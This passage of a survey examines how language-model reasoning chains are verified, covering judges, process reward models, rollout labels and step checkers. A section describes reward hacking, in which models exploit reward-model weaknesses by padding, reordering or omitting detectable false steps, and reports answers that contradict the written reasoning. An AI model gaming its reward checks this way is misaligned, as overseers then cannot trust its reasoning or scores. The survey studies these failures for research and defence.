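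Deleted steps pose a similar problem. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) removed a required step from grade-school solutions and asked four models of up to 26 billion parameters whether the answer followed. The models passed 78–99% of the solutions, which Madiraju notes is defensible where a reader can infer the missing step from the rest. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions that contained an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step.

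Judges also miss larger gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of their chains and asked three judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were still about 3. When GPT-4.1 could see which steps were missing, it gave an average of 2.2.

Judges also make mistakes about steps that are written out. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with human experts on proofs for logic puzzles. Even with reference proofs, the judges agreed with the experts on only 77–87% of individual steps. When a solution with a missing step still passes, the judges may have filled the gap themselves.

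Filling a gap is harmless if the missing step is true. Suppose the black plastic calculation had left out step 4 and gone straight from the 60 kg adult to "about 83% of the reference dose". The false product would not appear on the page, and a judge that assumed the gap could be filled would miss the error unless it did the multiplication.

Evidence from outside mathematics also suggests that omissions are often hard to catch. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges were better at telling faulty medical records from clean ones when the fault was in a dose, a unit or a patient identifier than when a step was missing. But misreported clinical values were the hardest faults to catch, so visible errors such as wrong numbers aren't always easier to catch than omissions.

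A judge can also discuss a line without checking it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) added an invented sentence to the replies of customer-service agents. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps of the record and declared it clean with a confidence of 0.92. In total, it missed 41 of the invented sentences, including 11 that it mentioned and accepted. A judge's step-by-step commentary therefore doesn't prove that the judge compared each claim with the evidence.

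### Right answers by shortcut

A model can also reach the right answer without the kind of argument the question calls for, for example by guessing a formula and checking that it fits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctorates look for such shortcuts in 300 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems, and the experts found them in 35%. The researchers had chosen the sample to include many suspected shortcuts, so this figure does not estimate how common they are. Their automatic judge found 61% of the shortcuts the experts identified.

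Whether a shortcut matters depends on why someone is reading the solution. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size and tried nearby primes until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure because the question was meant to test number theory. But someone who only needs the primes can rely on the answer, because a number has only one factorisation into primes and the final multiplication therefore proves it right. A guessed formula that fits two known cases is less reliable, because other formulas may fit them too.

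### How well people do

People make some of the same mistakes as models. Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who each solved three grade-school problems and graded solutions to nine others. They solved 81% of the problems and correctly identified 75% of the solutions that combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. That was better than most of the nine models did, although the models' set included harder problems. On solutions with a deleted step, people did little better than chance. At least for these short problems, they took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem.

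Layout may also affect what people notice. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented the same kinds of solution in six formats to 50 people recruited in classes at Oregon State University. All the solutions came from GPT-5 and ended in the right answer, but some contained one planted error. Participants had to pick out the faulty step or say there was none.

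| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Located the planted error | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
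| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The format that people liked best led to many more mistakes than plain reasoning. A plan may make a solution seem well organised and draw attention away from the individual steps, or readers may spend effort comparing the plan with its execution.

Chance and the choice of errors may explain a good part of the gap between plain reasoning and plans, because the numbers are small. The favourite won by 13 votes to 11. Each participant saw each format once in this part of the study, and the false-alarm rates are consistent with two mistakes in 26 sound solutions for the plain format and five in 26 for the plan. The difference in localisation is larger, but each format had only six different solutions with planted errors, so one or two hard-to-spot errors could account for much of it. The format that shows the most common of several attempts also uses plain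 step-by-step reasoning, with a note of how many attempts agreed, yet people located 73% of the errors in that format and 95.5% in the plain one.

The solutions averaged only 3.8 steps, which is a bigger limitation for anyone checking a long calculation. A reader can redo four steps in a minute or two, and even a random guess would often find the error. If readers raised false alarms at the same rate per step as they did in the plain format, they would report at least one error in almost nine out of ten correct 100-step chains. Readers might become more careful or more tired over that length, and the study can't show which.

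Spreadsheets give a better idea of how people cope with a larger calculation. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% when they then met in groups of three. If every error had been equally easy to spot and the students had missed them independently, three people together would have found about 95%. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everyone, much as different language models tend to fail on the same question. Each reader an overseer adds therefore takes as much work as the one before but finds fewer new errors.

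## Training models on their steps as well as their answers

Checking a long chain takes a lot of work, so an overseer would gain a lot from models that make fewer errors. Developers can train a model with *outcome supervision*, where the training signal depends only on whether the final answer is right, or with *process supervision*, where it depends on whether each step is right.

Suppose a chain has steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and the trainers know the right answer. The outcome label $y$ is 1 if the chain ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each step $s_i$ also has a process label $y_i$, which *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) sets to 1 if all the steps up to and including $s_i$ are correct. Since the division into steps is a choice, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats outcome supervision as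 the trivial case in which the whole chain is one step.

The black plastic calculation shows how the labels differ. We take the intake of 34,700 ng as given and assume that an answer key lists the result as 8.3% of the reference dose.

| Version of the calculation | Final answer | Outcome label | Process labels, steps 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| As published, with 42,000 in step 4 | 83% | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
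| With 3,470 in step 1 and 42,000 in step 4 | 8.3% | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Outcome supervision penalises the published version without showing where it went wrong. It also fully rewards the last version, in which two wrong numbers cancel out.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two methods on GSM8K, the collection of grade-school problems. They trained one version of their 70-billion-parameter model to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Another version made many attempts at each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% for the first and 23.5% for the second. But when people read solutions with right answers, they found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's.

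The researchers then added *reward models*, which are trained to score solutions. Developers use them to pick the best of several attempts, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best of the models rewarded directly for right answers alone made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model.

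The lowest figure, 3.4%, came from a model trained first to imitate human solutions and then against a reward model trained only on outcome labels. A similar run without the human solutions reached 5.5%. The reward models trained on outcome labels agreed better with people's step labels than with the outcome labels. This may be because spotting a bad step is the easiest way to predict a wrong answer on short problems. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

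The step-error rates are also noisy, because each comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if mistakes counted only when both raters reported them, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. Under the same two rules, the 3.8% rate would be 0.5% and 7.1%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) used harder problems and collected far more labels. They paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most from the labellers, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly.

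They then had a fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and let each method choose one solution per problem. The process-trained reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome-trained one for 72.4%, a difference of 29 problems. The most common answer was right for 69.6%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Their large reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. Training on process labels gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers think this is because a wrong answer shows only that some step failed, and most solutions to hard problems fail somewhere, so each outcome label carries little information. They think Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage in final answers because that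 study had too few process labels.

But the test counted final answers, so while it shows that step labels help a reward model pick solutions with correct answers, it doesn't measure how often the steps in those solutions were sound. The researchers also didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### From step scores to one score

A *process reward model* reads a solution and gives a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 after each step. In the form that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) give in *Math-Shepherd*, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

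$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\big].$$

If the model gives the false step 4 a score of 0.9, that step adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. A score of 0.2 adds only 0.22. So training pushes the scores of bad steps towards 0 and those of good steps towards 1.

Choosing between whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, and Wang and colleagues take the lowest. *VersaPRM* (2025) also considers the average and the score of the last step. Suppose a reward model scores the steps of the published calculation 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.86. The table compares this calculation with two invented 100-step chains.

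| Chain | Product | Minimum | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, with the false one scored 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 100 correct steps, each scored 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The same, but one false step in the middle scored 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If each score were an accurate probability that the step is right given the earlier ones, the product would be the probability that the whole chain is right. In practice, the product penalises length, and here it ranks the correct long chain below the faulty short one. A single false step among 100 barely changes the average. It lowers the minimum however long the chain is, but one correct step wrongly given a low score is enough to give a correct chain a low minimum, and a longer chain has more steps where this can happen. The last score works only if the model has learned to keep its scores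 low after an error, which labels that stop at the first error, like those in PRM800K, don't teach.

### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with labels computed from *rollouts*, fresh completions sampled from a partial solution. They cut a solution after a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and compared the answers with the answer key. A step's *soft* label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. Its *hard* label is 1 if at least one rollout does.

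In one of their examples, the task is to find $p(0) + p(4)$ for a polynomial of degree four with leading coefficient 1, given that three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer is 24. The first step writes $p(x) = (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-r)$, where $r$ is the unknown fourth root. Three rollouts from that step give 24, 24 and 20, so its soft label is 2/3 and its hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues used the hard labels to train reward models. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 256 solutions per problem, the reward model trained on steps selected a correct answer for 44.5% of competition problems, compared with 40.4% for one trained on final answers. Using step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%.

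However, a rollout tests whether the model can still reach the answer, which doesn't establish that the step is correct. A model that continues from 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 may redo the multiplication and arrive at 8.3%, so the false step gets a good label. A correct step can also get a bad label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. If each rollout has a one in ten chance of succeeding, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. A hard label, which needs only one success, is then equally likely to be good for a false step that the model sometimes corrects and for a true step in a problem that it usually fails.

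In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by comparing three sources of labels. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and had first trained their own reward models on rollout labels, with disappointing results. The table gives scores on *ProcessBench*. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty chains whose first error the reward model located and the share of sound chains it passed, so it is low if either share is low. The last column shows how often the reward model picked a right answer from eight attempts.

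| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Overall score | Grade-school subset | Hardest subset | Right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The human labels gave the best overall score with the least data, but they were for a different set of solutions. Rollouts and the judge can be compared more directly because they labelled the same solutions. On the hardest subset, the reward model trained on rollouts accepted only 54% of the error-free chains, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. One would expect this if many correct steps had been marked wrong because the model continuing from them couldn't finish the problem. Rollouts did best on grade-school problems, where a model that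 continues from a correct step usually succeeds.

In the last column, the three sources rank in the opposite order, although the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all of them at 66.2%. A reward model trained to predict success will tend to pick solutions that reach the right answer, including those with a flawed argument. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer, which suggests that the models had partly reverted to judging outcomes.

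As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge put the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### Learning where the error is from the answer alone

Other researchers use no step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a reward model on outcomes only, but defines a solution's score as the logarithm of the probability the trained model assigns to it divided by the probability a reference model assigns to it. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score can be split into a share for each step.

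*The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that adding up shares gives every step equal credit for the outcome, whichever one was responsible. It starts instead from the rule that a chain is wrong if any step is wrong. The model estimates a probability of error $p_t$ for the chain up to each step $t$, and combines these estimates into one prediction about the whole chain:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

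The weights $w_t$ are larger where the model estimates a higher probability of error, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how much larger. If the estimates for the published calculation are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, a temperature of 1 gives $\hat p = 0.64$, between the average of 0.47 and the maximum of 0.9. Training compares $\hat p$ with the outcome label. Using the maximum would follow the rule more directly, but when the researchers tried it, the model soon made useful predictions only at the end of the chain. The last estimate covers every step, so the model could fit the label without making useful estimates earlier in the chain.

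With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored 40.2 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method that used no human step labels and 27.8 for *Math-Shepherd*'s rollouts. The gains came on the two easier subsets, but on the hardest one it scored 19.9, compared with 25.1 for the log-ratio method. All three overall scores are well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels.

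A further experiment suggests that the shortfall comes from using the final answer as the label, since the steps behind a right answer may still be wrong. The researchers reduced the human labels in PRM800K to one per chain, which recorded whether any step was wrong. Their method, trained on these labels, nearly matched a model trained on every step label. So a model can learn to locate errors from one label per chain, provided that label is accurate.

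*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines a fifth of PRM800K with a larger number of outcome labels, and allows for errors that the solver later corrects. Its model estimates the probabilities that each step breaks a valid argument or repairs a broken one. Suppose the false product in step 4 has a break probability of 0.9, which cuts the probability that the argument is valid from 1 to 0.1. If the next line corrects the product and has a repair probability of 0.8, the probability of a valid argument rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Compared with the Qwen team's reward model, the method improved results by an average of 5.6% when its scores guided a search for solutions and 2.1% when they were used as rewards.

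### Whether step labels are needed

Many developers have decided that step labels aren't worth the trouble. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek described how they produced a strong reasoning model by rewarding right answers and correct format. They listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts for three reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check, and a model trained against a learned reward model will find ways to exploit it. They still thought such reward models were useful for ranking finished solutions. An earlier paper, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, reported that step rewards raised accuracy on grade-school problems but lowered it on competition problems.

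*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is a theoretical paper that compares a learner that sees a reward at each step with one that sees only the total at the end. If the training data cover the relevant solutions well enough, the second learner needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, whereas an exponential factor had seemed possible. A polynomial factor can still be large for a chain of 1,000 steps. The theorem also concerns learning to earn a high total reward, and if only the final answer is rewarded, the version of the black plastic calculation with two cancelling errors receives full reward.

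Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that answer rewards improve the steps too. The training method they study samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose half the chains in a group are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The average reward is then 0.55. A sound chain beats the average by 0.35 in expectation, and an unsound one falls short by the same amount, so training makes sound chains more common. In general, if a share $q$ of the chains is sound, and sound and unsound chains succeed with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the expected advantage of a sound chain is

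$$a - \big[qa + (1-q)b\big] = (1-q)(a-b).$$

The pressure towards sound reasoning therefore depends on $a - b$, and it disappears if unsound chains succeed just as often.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after such training. When they counted only right answers, the original model caught up if both had enough attempts. When they also required a judge to approve the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent sets of competition problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was smaller on easier problems and absent on a set with many physics questions. The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues casts doubt on that judge. However, models that learned by imitating chains the Qwen model wrote after training did better on new problems than models that imitated its earlier chains, and this result does not depend on the judge's verdicts.

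Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found that answer rewards can also make written reasoning worse. They first taught models to write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could find and check each claim. In chess, the claims include the moves worth considering and the chance of winning after each, which a chess engine can verify. In grade-school mathematics, they include each calculation. The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding either the answer alone or both the answer and the claims. The chess results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the mathematics results are for one with 0.6 billion.

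| Measure | Format training only | Then answer rewards | Then answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: found the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess: chose the move its own analysis rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Mathematics: right answers | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Mathematics: correct arithmetic in the steps | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics: final answer matched the reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

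With answer rewards alone, the models gave more right answers, but their answers more often contradicted their written reasoning. In a second chess model, the share of moves that agreed with the analysis fell from 98% to 31%. According to the abstract, answer rewards also made the arithmetic in the steps worse, but the results show a slight improvement. Step rewards improved both arithmetic and consistency without reducing the number of right answers. These improvements are not very surprising, because the step rewards directly targeted arithmetic and consistency.

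The two studies are compatible if the effect of answer rewards depends on whether the model needs its written steps. A model that can solve a competition problem only by writing out sound reasoning has to improve its steps to earn more reward. If it can pick a good chess move without the written analysis, the analysis can get worse without lowering the reward. A long calculation is probably closer to the first case, but answer rewards still wouldn't discourage errors that cancel out or don't affect the answer, like many of those in the hardest subset of *ProcessBench*.

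The program that Kim and colleagues used needs no human labels, and persuasive wording can't make it accept bad arithmetic. It would reject 7,000 × 60 = 42,000. But it can check only the kinds of claim that its designers anticipated, and it would accept a correct multiplication of numbers taken from a misread formula.

Mathematical proofs need a different approach, because they often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a *verifier* to list a proof's faults and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, initially using proofs scored by experts. A verifier rewarded only for matching the experts' scores could give the right score while inventing faults. So the researchers trained a second model to rate whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and included this rating in the verifier's reward. The second model's average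 quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of that rise may not reflect better reports, because the verifier was trained partly to get high ratings from the same model.

DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model on the verifier's scores and also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek had returned to rewarding the argument within a year of giving up on process reward models, although its verifier judged whole proofs and did not need to score every step.

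### Steps that only look right

A learned reward model makes mistakes, and training against it exploits them. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one faulty chain in 100. The risk is small for a single chain, but if a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it can't solve, about ten faulty chains get top marks, and picking the highest score returns one of them. In reinforcement learning, the effect builds up through what researchers call *reward hacking*. Each round of training makes the model more likely to produce chains with whatever features earned the undeserved marks, and the next round reinforces those features again.

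Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, looked for features that a model could exploit. They took 4,687 mathematics solutions, about half with a planted error, and compared the scores that five process reward models gave before and after changes meant to leave the solutions' correctness unchanged. Each change added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered independent steps, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

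The table shows how often each alteration raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

| Process reward model | Padding | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Padding can pay when the solution's score is the average of its step scores. Shihab and colleagues show that adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to $k$ steps with average $\bar r$ changes the result by

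$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\big).$$

With the invented scores given earlier, the six steps of the published calculation average 0.83. Adding six lines, each scored 0.98, that restate the reference dose and the body weight raises the average to 0.90 without correcting the false product. If the solution's score is instead the minimum or product of the step scores, extra steps can't raise it unless they also change the scores of the existing steps.

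The low figures for RLHFlow-PRM don't make it the safest choice, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best of the five reached only 0.43. For Math-Shepherd, reordering the steps cut the correlation from 0.38 to about 0.23.

Some of these changes may have been justified. People checked a sample of the reordered solutions and found that about 11% were no longer valid. The researchers removed the invalid ones they found but didn't check every solution by hand. The 10% rise is also relative, so an increase from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. Above all, the solutions were fixed in advance, and nobody trained a model against these scores. The experiment identifies weaknesses that a model could exploit in training, but doesn't show how quickly it would find them.

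Defences were only partly successful. Combining Math-Shepherd's score with a general-purpose model's verdict separated altered from unaltered solutions moderately well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Penalising length helped against padding but not against reordering, which leaves the length unchanged.

A model can also exploit minimum and product scores by leaving out the kind of step that the reward model recognises as false, because such steps lower a chain's score the most under either rule. The black plastic calculation would have scored better without line 4. The fixed format of Kim and colleagues offers some protection because it specifies which claims the model has to write down.

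Reward hacking also limits what an overseer can learn from a step score. If developers trained a model against a reward model, the errors that remain in its reasoning are disproportionately ones that the reward model misses. The same reward model would then give high scores to many of the faulty steps in a finished calculation, so the overseer would need a checker that was not used in training.

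## Checkers that try to name the wrong step

An overseer can give a finished calculation to a *checker*, a program that reads the problem and the numbered steps and identifies the first wrong step, if it finds one. When the checker is right, it saves the overseer nearly all the reading, but it can also miss an error or lead the overseer to study a correct step.

### How the scoring works

The *ProcessBench* scores given earlier for reward models are F1 scores, which penalise both kinds of failure. If *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names exactly the labelled step, and *c* the share of sound solutions it passes, F1 is their harmonic mean:

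$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of sound solutions passed and the share of errors located for a range of models. On the hardest subset, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passed 96.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors. The ordinary average of the two is about 58, but F1 is 2 × 19.0 × 96.3 ÷ (19.0 + 96.3) = 31.7. OpenAI's o1-mini passed 91.7% and located 74.8%, for an F1 of 82.4. A checker that passes every solution or flags every solution scores 0.

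F1 counts near misses as wrong, and they are common. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on *ProcessBench* and took the majority of eight verdicts. In 96.2% of cases, the majority verdict was right about whether the solution contained an error. It was within one step of the right answer in 90.4% of cases and exactly right in 84.7%.

Checkers also find some wrong steps by luck. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the best guess based on position alone finds the wrong step in 19–23% of faulty solutions, depending on the subset. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, located 52% of the errors in grade-school solutions but only 33% in the hardest subset, where position alone would locate 22.5%.

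### False alarms in long chains

If a checker wrongly flags each sound step with probability *f*, independently of the others, it flags at least one step in a sound chain of *N* steps with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will flag nearly two thirds of sound 50-step chains. If a chain's only error is at step 50 and the checker reports the first step it rejects, it will stop at an earlier, sound step 63% of the time, however good it is at recognising the real error.

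On *ProcessBench*, o1-mini passed 97.9% of the sound grade-school solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 95.6% of the sound solutions in one of the olympiad subsets, which average 8.7. Both figures correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.4–0.5% per step. If that rate held, o1-mini would flag around a third or more of sound 100-step chains. Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model, passed 82.9% and 31.9% of the same two sets. The extra length alone would have lowered its pass rate only to about 73%, so it must also raise more false alarms per step when the mathematics is harder.

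Checking each flaw a second time can reduce false alarms. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has to confirm every flaw it finds, and it reopens the step if the objection doesn't hold up. If the second check removed three out of four false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 2% per step would fall to 0.5%, and the share of correct 50-step chains with at least one flag would fall from 64% to 22%. The gain would be smaller if the model repeated its first mistake, and a second check can also dismiss a real error.

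Making a checker more lenient reduces false alarms too, but lets more errors through. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, adjusted strictness directly inside models of up to 20 billion parameters. They recorded a model's activations at the paragraph break before each verdict, then subtracted the average for wrongly accepted steps from the average for correctly rejected ones. Adding this difference to the activations while the model worked made it stricter, and adding a vector built from false rejections made it more lenient. Applying either vector to every solution improved one half of F1 but worsened the other. They got better results by first using the activations to estimate whether a solution was likely to be sound, then choosing which vector to apply.

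The accept-or-reject signal is present before the model writes its comment on the step, which suggests that some comments only justify a decision the model has already made. In one case, Qwen3-8B accepted (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 = *x* + 44 after repeating the solution's numbers. With the strict vector added, it calculated the sum and got *x* + 59.

### Scores and critiques

The simplest checker picks the first step whose score from a process reward model falls below a threshold. With the invented scores used earlier for the black plastic calculation (0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.86), a threshold of 0.5 picks step 4, but a threshold of 0.96 picks step 3, a correct step. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for two such models at the value that worked best on grade-school problems, which may not have suited the harder problems.

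A score doesn't include a reason, so an overseer may not see what is supposed to be wrong with the named step. *Generative* checkers write a critique before the verdict. One problem in *ProcessBench* is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The model QwQ-32B-Preview ran a test that an overseer can quickly repeat. It tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the step as wrong.

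In 2025, Khalifa and colleagues introduced ThinkPRM, a model trained to write such critiques step by step. Zhao and colleagues introduced GenPRM the same year, which also writes and runs short programs as part of its critique.

Longer critiques tend to be better. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had models label each step of olympiad solutions as right or wrong. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick critiques from the smaller gpt-oss-20b hardly helped.

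### What the checker gets to see

Most process reward models judge a step from the problem and the steps so far. The GPRM checker of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also receives its own earlier verdicts and all the later steps. It checks whether each step agrees with what came before, is used reasonably by later steps, is valid in itself, and still serves the problem. In the researchers' tests, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the checker named the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. Much of this reduction came from exploratory detours, which look like errors until the solution returns from them.

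The approach of Wu, Kong and colleagues is to remove the detours first:

1. A language model condenses the long chain into a short solution, keeping only the steps that led to the answer.
2. The checker, OPV, goes through the short version and names the first wrong step, with an explanation.

The short version is also quicker for experts to label. To use their time well, the researchers ran OPV several times on each solution and sent experts mainly those on which its verdicts varied. They collected more than 40,000 labels this way. In reinforcement learning, OPV lost a point if it misjudged whether a solution contained an error. Otherwise, it received a reward that shrank with the distance between the step it named and the labelled one.

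On the researchers' own test set of 2,200 condensed solutions, OPV was exactly right in 71.9% of cases, compared with 61.0% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. On *ProcessBench*, where the solutions are already short, it did slightly worse than gpt-oss-120b. If the model that shortens a chain corrects an error or drops the line that contains it, OPV checks a better argument than the original. These tests can't detect that weakness because the experts labelled the condensed versions.

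Another way to reduce how much the checker reads is to show it only what a step depends on. Ling and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their solver cited the earlier statements that each step used, and their checker saw only those. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, apply the idea to proofs not written with checking in mind. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. A checker then examines each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another model decides which objections are serious. The whole procedure can run several times, and one serious objection in any run is enough to reject the proof.

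In the black plastic calculation, a checker should reject the module for step 4, where the error began, and accept the module for step 5, which takes the 42,000 as given. By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that the first step a forward checker rejects may come after the one where the error began.

One solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The checker detected the difference when the two statements were side by side in one short module. On *Hard2Verify*, the method and an ordinary judge both found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. Its modules also stayed about the same length as proofs got longer, which should help with long chains. The method depends on a faithful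 rewrite, so it includes an optional loop in which a model compares the modules with the original and repairs discrepancies.

Finally, a solver can make its own errors easier to find by writing its reasoning in steps that are each one complete thought. It can then point to a specific step as wrong and restart from the last sound one. With an ordinary chain, researchers have to divide the text into steps afterwards. They usually cut at blank lines, which can split a single derivation in two, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury*.

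Whether a model can find its own errors depends on the model. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so they may have been subtler.

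### Three benchmarks

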